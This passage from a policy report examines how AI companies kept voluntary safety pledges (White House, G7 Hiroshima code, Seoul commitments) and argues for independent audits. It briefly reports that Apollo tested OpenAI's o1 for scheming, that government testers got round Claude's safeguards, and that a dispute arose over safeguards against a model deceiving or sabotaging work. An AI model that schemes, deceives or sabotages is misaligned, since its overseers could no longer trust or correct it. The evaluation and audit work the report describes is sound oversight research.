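Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI got the point only for joining one event, while Salesforce reported two outside exercises and did not get it. A stricter scorer could have passed four companies, and one who also believed Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce could have passed 12. The researchers applied their criteria openly and published their reasons, so this wide range mostly reflects the companies' limited disclosure and the White House's loose wording of the promise.

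None of the eight points proves that a company kept the promise in full. The commitment covered all major releases within its scope, but a company could get the point without showing that outsiders had tested each one.

### Disclosing and complying

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. As they acknowledge, the company may still have done the work without disclosing it. This matters most for weight security, because a company that explains exactly how it guards its weights may help someone steal them. A zero in that category is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so companies could safely disclose some information.

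Companies had less excuse for not reporting on their red-teaming. Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that required disclosure, but companies also promised, in the red-teaming commitment, to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in public reports. A company that thoroughly tested a model within the scope clause but published nothing about the testing still broke part of that commitment.

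Scores can also be too high, since the researchers had to trust what companies wrote about themselves. They gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. An auditor with access to internal records could catch both kinds of mistake by finding undisclosed work and checking whether disclosed work took place.

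The commitments were also limited in scope, so some zeros may reflect a failure to do something the company had never promised. Microsoft signed the July version, which covered only models beyond the industry frontier, but the study scored it on Phi-4, a small model that may not have been covered. The September signatories had to consider the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", but the study required companies to address all five to earn the point for risk coverage. An image generator such as Adobe's could hardly copy itself, so Adobe had a fair reason not to test for that.

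### Whether the pledge changed anything

The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Some of the evidence is older than the pledge. Meta got a point for a climate partnership it had described in 2022, and Salesforce got one for a child-safety task force documented in a 2019 source. Unlike the researchers who studied Responsible Care, Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores and no comparison group. Scoring a few developers that had not signed, such as Mistral or xAI, would have helped a little.

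Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. These two comparisons are almost the same, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September average. They are therefore not separate evidence that signing early and joining the Forum made companies more responsible.

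Selection could explain most of this. Large frontier developers already had red teams, safety researchers and staff to write long technical reports, so they had less to lose by signing. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

Forum membership itself earned a company two information-sharing points, which account for about seven percentage points of the Forum's 34-point advantage. One of these was for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. That point seems generous, because the members didn't sign a formal agreement to share such information until March 2025, three months after the study's cut-off, though they may have shared some informally before then.

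Wang and colleagues also cite a first-anniversary investigation by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got answers from six. She found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and less progress on information sharing and reporting by outsiders. Her findings roughly match the scores, but they also relied on the companies' own accounts.

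### Three recommendations, and what became of the pledge

Wang and colleagues' first recommendation is that each commitment set a specific goal and state what evidence would show that a company had met it. Otherwise, companies can grade themselves generously. For example, Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing something that was not already public, and the commitment's wording does not make clear which reading is correct.

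They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company or its place in the supply chain. Protecting model weights is urgent for OpenAI and makes little sense for a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models. The September version recognised that companies had different responsibilities but set the same eight promises for all of them.

The third recommendation is to let the public verify what companies do. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing on what it did for each commitment and whether it changed anything because of the pledge. This would fix the study's biggest problem, the lack of evidence, with little effort. But a company could write a misleading report, so an independent party would still have to check the records behind the most important claims.

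According to the White House, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the pledge. The order was short-lived, but its repeal did not cancel the companies' promises. The companies had said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but they did not name anyone to decide when that had happened.

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that matched its actions to its pledges. In early 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from the part of its website that tracks such pledges. The watchdog group The Midas Project noticed the change, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments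 To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In its July 2026 update, Anthropic links its safety practices to the G7 code of conduct and several later pledges, but not to the 2023 White House commitments. It still describes external red-teaming and bug bounties, which were part of those commitments. Of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord, all except SpaceX had also signed the 2023 pledge.

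## October 2023 to 2026: the G7 code of conduct and its public reports

Wang and colleagues wanted each company to report publicly on how it had kept its promises to the White House. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, later arranged similar reporting for a comparable set of promises. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on advanced AI, at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October 2023, they agreed on a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

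The code consists of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Many of these actions resemble the White House commitments, including testing systems, guarding model weights, reporting what systems can do and labelling AI-generated content. But the White House promise of red-teaming covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, while the G7 wants developers to apply its actions to advanced systems at every stage, including after release. The G7 also listed more risks for testers to consider, such as threats to democratic values and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

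### Outside testing in the code

The first action is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks, which "includes employing diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming. The testing should "seek to ensure the trustworthiness, safety and security of systems" throughout their lifecycle, "so that they do not pose unreasonable risks". Developers should test at several points, particularly before release, and deal with the problems they find. To support the testing, they should try to keep their data, processes and decisions traceable, as the OECD had recommended in 2019.

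The G7 code describes internal "and" external testing, which is stronger than the "and/or" in NIST's framework. A company that uses only its own staff is not doing what the G7 described, but it could still claim to follow the code. The G7 wants companies to take each action "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", and the company decides how large its risks are.

In other ways the code is about as loose as the White House pledge. The G7 did not define independence or unreasonable risk, or specify what outside testers may see. Under the code, companies should publish transparency reports on significant new releases, and the suggested contents include red-teaming results, but companies write these reports themselves.

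The G7 therefore asked for outsiders to help test AI systems, but not for independent audits of whether companies were following the code. To check compliance, it encouraged companies to set up "self-assessment mechanisms" and promised to develop monitoring tools of its own.

### A public questionnaire

In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to finding a way to monitor how companies applied the code. The G7 gave the job to the OECD, and the resulting tool was a questionnaire. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from 10 countries between July and September 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The participants included AI developers, research institutes and firms specialising in AI compliance and auditing.

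The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, opened in February 2025. It had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, in seven sections. One question was how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development. Another was whether it uses "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks "and if yes, how". The form had no questions about which models the external experts had tested, what access they had, or what they found.

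Before submitting the form, an organisation ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful. The OECD then publishes the answers in full and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Participating organisations can receive recognition under a Hiroshima brand, but the OECD warns that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the code. Customers who see only the brand may never read that warning.

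This is still an improvement on Responsible Care, whose members sent their self-assessments to their trade association. Anyone can read a Hiroshima report, and rivals, journalists or the company's own staff might recognise a false answer, though they would find a vague one much harder to challenge.

### What companies wrote about outside testers

The OECD published 20 reports by the end of May 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea and a German consultancy with fewer than ten staff. Three of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord (Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) did not file in this first round.

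*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. Many organisations reported red-teaming, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* lists the ten most relevant findings, none of which covers how many companies used outside testers or what the testers found.

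The individual reports contain more, though how much varies by company. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 100 outside red-teamers before it launched GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries, together spoke 45 languages, and had several months of access to versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI also names the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. METR had tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could work on its own, and Apollo had tested o1 for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

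This is a fairly good answer. It identifies some of the testers and settles, for one model, whether outsiders would see a finished model or earlier versions, a question Ee and O'Brien had raised about the White House pledge. But GPT-4o was almost a year old by then, and the answer doesn't establish that outsiders tested later models in the same way. OpenAI promises to report outside assessors' findings only "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide when that is. It also doesn't mention delaying or cancelling any release because of what outsiders found.

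Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much less informative. When asked about outside expertise and about how it tests systems before release, the company referred readers to the same section of its website, "Internal and External Risk Assessments". Most of its other answers also refer readers to its website, and the report does not name any outside tester.

A short report is weak evidence that a company did little testing. Anthropic scored almost as high as OpenAI in the study of the White House commitments. A company can change its website at any time, as Anthropic had recently done with its White House pledges. The OECD keeps the report, but a reader who follows its references a year later may find different text or none.

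*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 of the 25 first-round reports and found that a third used links extensively. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. It lists Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. The reports are hard to compare because some companies described only their general practices, while others also included details of particular models.

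Even the more detailed answers were mostly "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more. These companies may instead send readers to documents they control.

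The form was partly to blame. A company that is asked whether it does something can answer "yes" and add a paragraph of generalities.

### Why these reports cannot replace an audit

An auditor could check OpenAI's answer against contracts and account records to see whether more than 100 people tested GPT-4o and how long they had. The auditor could also compare the testers' notes with what OpenAI published to see whether the company had left out anything serious. These checks might take a few days for one model. Outside readers cannot make them, however carefully the company wrote its report.

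The reports are useful for an audit because they put a company's claims in writing. Bogen and colleagues recommend a modest next step called "audit transparency". Each report would state whether an independent auditor had checked any part of it and, if so, who did the check, when, and what they found. A company could still choose to have no audit, but readers would know which answers no independent auditor had checked.

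According to the OECD, participating companies strongly objected to ranking the reports, because rankings could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Their concern is reasonable. Suppose one company admits that its filter misses 4% of dangerous requests, and another writes only that its filter is "robust". A careless ranking would favour the second company, although the first has told its customers more.

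This is a poor argument against audits, though. Rankings can make it riskier to be candid, but an auditor would confirm the first company's figure and ask the second for evidence, which makes it riskier to exaggerate. Without audits or rankings, a company gets little credit for careful work. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this weakens the incentive to take part, and that some companies may not want easier comparisons if these would expose gaps in their practices.

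### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after testing it with organisations from seven countries. The main aim was to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, though many have follow-ups. Organisations can answer a large share of them by ticking boxes. Symbols beside each question show whether it is for companies that build models, build applications or only use them. The revised version also adds questions about AI agents.

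The questions on outside testing survived, but in a different form:

| Subject | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | An open question on whether and how the organisation uses independent expertise | A box for "independent third-party red teaming" |
| Government testers | No specific question | Whether national AI safety or security institutes are involved |
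| Decisions to release a system | How the organisation tests whether a system is ready | Who decides and on what evidence, with independent external testing as one example |
| Limits on risk | How the organisation defines types of risk, such as unreasonable risks | How it sets the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable |
| Independent auditors | No mention | One of the groups that may have access to reporting channels or work with the organisation on reducing wide-ranging risks |

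The boxes will make it easy to count how many companies use outside red-teamers, but they will hide large differences in the work, because a company can tick the same box for a token exercise as for months of testing by specialists. A careful company can give details in its answer to the question on release decisions, but it no longer has to describe how it uses outsiders.

The question on thresholds is an improvement. If a company publishes the point at which it considers a risk unreasonable, an auditor can check the company's decisions against it. However, a company without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision-making instead, and a company that does set a threshold can set it very high.

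The OECD's changes match several of Bogen and colleagues' recommendations, including mixing structured with open questions and giving clearer guidance for different kinds of company. The OECD did not add a question on whether anyone had independently checked the answers.

More than 50 organisations promised in May to complete the new form. According to the OECD's list, 20 of the 55 it had named had published a report in 2026 by 30 November. Those that had not included Amazon, whose only report was from October 2025, and Mistral AI, a French developer that had never published one. This is a low rate for a promise that only involved filling in a form, but the pledge had no firm deadline, so it would be unfair to call the promise broken.

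The list had 35 reports from 2026, including new ones from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had filed again, which suggests that many found the exercise worth repeating. Most of the newcomers, such as a Paris transport operator and a French freelancing platform, were not frontier developers, so growth in the number of reports is weak evidence that more frontier models undergo outside tests. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the OECD plans to cover reports that it received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. That analysis could include the first simple count of companies that tick the box for outside red-teaming.

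### The standards proposal at Évian

AI executives suggested a more ambitious approach at a working lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

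The companies had a commercial interest in a shared standard, since it's cheaper to follow one set of rules than many. But it could also provide the criteria that the Hiroshima code lacks. If it specified how much help with a biological weapon is too much, for example, auditors could test every company's models against that limit instead of limits each company chose for itself.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thought the G7 should accept the offer with two changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argued that governments and civil society must help write the standards, because a process limited to technical questions would give companies "the appearance of accountability but without substance". He also wanted the standards to be enforceable, and cited two precedents from finance. The G7 set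 up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and failure to comply could lead to blacklisting. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

Wheeler called for "accountability audits" of companies' conduct, which are closer to independent audits than anything in the Hiroshima code. But he mostly had competition in mind, such as whether large AI companies give other developers access to computing power. A company could pass such an audit even if its newest model helped people carry out cyberattacks.

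Evidence from other industries doesn't quite support Wheeler's view that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". ISO 14001 and Responsible Care were both voluntary, but the main studies found a benefit only from ISO 14001. It required outside audits, though these may not fully explain the benefit. The Hiroshima framework has neither penalties nor audits, but companies could add audits without waiting for a law.

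Wheeler's article does not mention the Hiroshima code, although the OECD had launched Version 2.0 less than three weeks before the lunch. He is probably not unusual. Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI, and about half of the 110 respondents knew of the reporting framework but not in detail. The public reports can put little pressure on companies if few people read them.

### The case for reporting before law

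The G7 presented its code as something for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. A sensible argument for this order is that regulators in 2023 had little idea which tests worked or what good practice looked like inside an AI company. If companies first answer the same questions about what they do, they can borrow from each other and begin to use the same terms, and lawmakers can later turn the best practices into requirements. Bogen and colleagues see this as a plausible route to shared standards, but think the OECD should explain more clearly how reporting is supposed to lead there.

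Some evidence supports the first part of that route. Several participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. These are companies' own accounts, and better communication does not necessarily make a model safer, but the benefit is believable and the cost was low. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had also joined a group that backs the process, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. If even a few of those governments favoured companies with independently checked reports when buying AI systems, companies would have a commercial reason to hire auditors.

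The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that belongs to the process's network of supporters, welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step. But in June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law, because voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The two positions are compatible, and the code is worded on the assumption that rules will follow.

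It is less clear that voluntary reporting has to come first. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) reviewed the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports and noted that the companies emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the common practice in the reports therefore seems to have come from law.

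## November 2023 to 2026: the AI summits, the Seoul commitments and the United Nations

Two days after the G7 leaders agreed on their code, a larger group of governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They did not call for third-party audits, although some later summaries credit them with doing so. Neither "audit" nor "third party" appears in the text.

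The governments declared that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. They listed safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet it. They also encouraged companies to be open and accountable about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could do all of this by testing its own models and publishing its plans.

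### Governments as testers

The mistake about audits may come from a second Bletchley document, *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's summary of a meeting it chaired on 2 November 2023. Ten countries and the EU, this time without China, met leaders of nine AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to the summary, governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models from their own countries, and the tests should take place before and after release and cover threats to national security, public safety and society.

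This was a step towards outside checks, although it gave the work to governments and set no limit on how dangerous a model could be. The companies agreed that working together on testing was important, but they did not promise in the document to hand over any model by any date.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a late April 2024 Politico report on four large developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK test their models before release. Almost six months after the agreement, three of the four had not yet provided access.

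The UK had launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to do this testing, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Access to models did improve. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published results from their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. The testers measured how much the models could help with biology, hacking and software engineering, and they got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts. Both sets of results were published after the models had gone on sale.

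The institute tests models by voluntary agreement with each company, but it does not audit the companies themselves. It is not a regulator, does not declare models safe, and leaves release decisions to the developer.

Government testers avoid the conflict of interest that ruined the Gujarat audits, because their funding comes from taxpayers, not from the companies they test. But a company still decides whether to give them access to its models, so an institute that wants to test the next model has some reason to be tactful about the current one. There is no public evidence that the UK institute has softened a finding.

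Other governments, including those of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, set up similar bodies. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments called for a wider network of such institutes, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. The network's first joint exercise that November used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so the institutes did not need a company's permission. The institutes compared their methods and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. Anyone rechecking an AI auditor's work, as the engineers in Gujarat rechecked the work of auditors there, would face the same problem.

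### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted the same day, were more specific. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025. All six companies behind the September 2026 accord have therefore signed the commitments, if xAI's signature counts for its owner, SpaceX.

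The main promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it will test for, what level of danger is too high, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

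The Seoul commitments were the most useful promise so far for an auditor, because they would provide limits to check. The White House pledge and the G7 code had no pass mark. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Each company would choose its own thresholds, so a pass would mean only that it had kept to its own limits.

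The promises about outsiders are much weaker, because of a few qualifying words.

| Wording in the commitments | What a signatory owes |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | To take account of outside results if it has any and thinks them relevant. It need not ask anyone for an evaluation. |
| Explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks, the framework and adherence to it | An explanation. "Nobody takes part" would be a complete answer. |
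| Continue developing and deploying "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds" | Its own judgement that it is still within its own limits. |
| Be open with the public, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information | An account of what it has done, leaving out whatever it decides is too sensitive. |

The second clause would have been close to a promise of an independent audit without the words "if at all". It separates three things an outsider could judge: how dangerous the models are, whether the framework is good enough, and whether the company follows it. Judging the third is an ordinary compliance audit. The signatories promised only to tell the public whether they had one, but this may still encourage audits, since a company may prefer to involve an outsider rather than disclose that it had not.

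The firmest promise to involve outsiders is in the introduction, where companies affirmed, without the qualifier "as appropriate", that they would carry out "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. The surrounding list closely follows the White House commitments of 2023 and is just as vague about the outsiders. Companies such as Mistral, Samsung and xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, now accepted much of it.

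### Who published a framework

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR had counted twelve frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from the late joiners Magic and Nvidia. xAI's was still a draft. The Midas Project applied a stricter test in February and found that most of the original sixteen had not kept every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The companies it said fell short included Meta and xAI, although both had published at least a draft.

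The count then stopped rising, and in December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the companies without one as 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

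Sixty percent is a poor rate for a promise to publish a document. Still, there is better evidence that the Seoul commitments changed what companies did than there is for the White House pledge. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable frameworks before Seoul. Several of the others published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and the name of Amazon's file includes "2-7" and "2-9", apparently the dates of its last edits. Companies that had meant to publish anyway would probably not all have chosen the same fortnight. It seems to have helped that the commitments set a fixed date and that anyone could check whether a company had published.

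### How many frameworks let outsiders check

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal whose lead author worked on the study, so the low scores partly reflect how far the frameworks are from one group's ideal.

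The scores for individual promises are more informative than the totals. The table gives the study's scores for external audit and review for the companies it discussed.

| Company | What its framework provided for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | A yearly external audit of whether it follows the framework | 90% |
| Anthropic | A roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures | 75% |
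| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and outside stress tests of safeguards | 50% |
| Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems, and red-teaming with outsiders | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Possible use of outside expertise, or general approval of outside review, with no commitment to an audit | 10% |

Only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic had promised anything like an independent audit of the whole framework. That is two of the twelve companies, or two of all twenty signatories. Microsoft mentioned "independent internal audit", which is done by Microsoft's own employees.

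Anthropic limited its promise to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If the policy required a report on whether a new model could help build a biological weapon, the reviewer would check that staff wrote the report and sent it to the right people, but not whether its conclusion was correct. This narrow audit would still catch a company that skipped its own tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews on the grounds that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks at all.

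OpenAI promised to have third parties evaluate a model only if OpenAI itself thought the release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) similarly describes how the Forum's members use outside assessors "where appropriate".

All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. A developer could therefore commission an outside evaluation and keep unfavourable results private without breaking its framework.

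The evidence that a company follows its framework usually comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", based on companies' survey answers. Eight months later the institute gave xAI a failing grade for overall safety. It found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about releasing a model. The institute's grades are not neutral, because it campaigns for tighter limits on AI and its index includes an indicator for endorsing its own statement on superintelligence. But an auditor with access to xAI's records could establish whether such a procedure exists.

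### When the company can rewrite the criteria

Many of these frameworks would be hard for even a good auditor to assess. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The Seoul signatories had agreed that outsiders should be able to tell when a company had crossed a threshold. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor can report little more than that the company considers the risk acceptable.

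Companies can also change their commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. It explained its reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company's approach changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped similar promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Yet the Seoul signatories had committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks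 below their thresholds.

There are reasonable arguments for such changes. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the public may be no safer and the careful company loses its influence. Companies also wrote their first frameworks with little experience, and it would make little sense to hold them forever to a threshold that turned out to measure the wrong thing. But an audit against the current framework cannot detect that a company has weakened its earlier commitments, so Anthropic could pass every part of an audit of its 2026 policy while doing less than it promised in 2024.

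Frequent revision also complicates audits. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, so someone auditing that year would need to know which version was in force on the day of each decision. An auditor could handle the revisions by reporting every change that weakened a promise, alongside the verdict on compliance.

Shared thresholds for severe risks would have removed some of this freedom by giving auditors criteria that no company could rewrite. Ministers in Seoul intended to work towards such thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but governments did not agree on any in Paris.

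### Two disputes over broken promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, without a report on its safety tests. A short report followed about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that a model counts as released once anyone can use it, even if its maker calls it experimental. They asked Google to set a date for future safety reports and to say who outside the company tests each model and when.

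Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

Google has the better case on the wording of the promise. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but set no deadline, so a report five weeks late still counts. But the parliamentarians were right about the promise's purpose. People who used the model in those weeks had no published test results to rely on, and Google's reply left unclear whether outside testers had finished their work before the release. An independent auditor could have checked this by comparing the testers' records with the release date.

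The second dispute was over what OpenAI's own framework required. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. It alleged that OpenAI had broken California law as well as its own policy.

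OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It was confident that it had complied.

OpenAI's reading is possible, and a company should know what it meant by its own rule. But OpenAI gave this reading when the stricter one would have put the release in breach. It also wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. An auditor could have asked for earlier drafts and internal guidance to see whether staff had read the rule this way before the release depended on it. If there was no such record, the auditor could have applied the ordinary meaning of the text and reported the disagreement.

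### The Chinese companies' commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and invest in safety research. A Carnegie article listed by METR argues that these promises mirror the Seoul commitments.

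The two sets of commitments are similar on testing. None of the Chinese promises listed here commits a company to an independent audit, and a company could use only its own staff for red-teaming. The practical difference is that the Seoul signatories had to publish a framework by a certain date, so outsiders could see which companies had failed to do so.

Chinese companies have mostly not published safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published one. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed the commitments and so had not promised one. Chinese regulations still subject these companies to some checks, including reporting duties. But foreign customers have less information about how Chinese developers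 handle severe risks, and auditors have no published thresholds to apply.

China has shown more interest in shared testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative asking organisations around the world to pool their tools for evaluating models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Common tests could eventually give auditors in different countries comparable evidence, but the initiative, like the Bletchley agreement on testing, covers evaluation and not audits.

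### From Paris to New Delhi

The deadline for the Seoul commitments fell in the week of the Paris summit in February 2025, so the summit was an occasion to check on them. The governments' joint statement was mostly about access to AI, sustainability and work. In it, the governments noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but did not list the companies that had missed the deadline or mention audits. China, which had not joined the Seoul Declaration, signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

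About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, this time with the United States, the United Kingdom and China among them. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. The declaration again does not mention audits. Companies at the summit separately promised to share combined data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Such testing is useful because a safeguard that works in English can fail in Hindi, but the companies did not promise to let outsiders check the results.

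The summits moved away from outside scrutiny as they grew. In 2023 a small group of governments accepted a role in external evaluations, but by 2026 a much larger group only recognised what industry chose to do. The larger membership is probably part of the reason, since a text that must suit the United States, China and dozens of countries with no frontier developer will tend to be less demanding. The testing institutes nevertheless continued their work.

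### The United Nations

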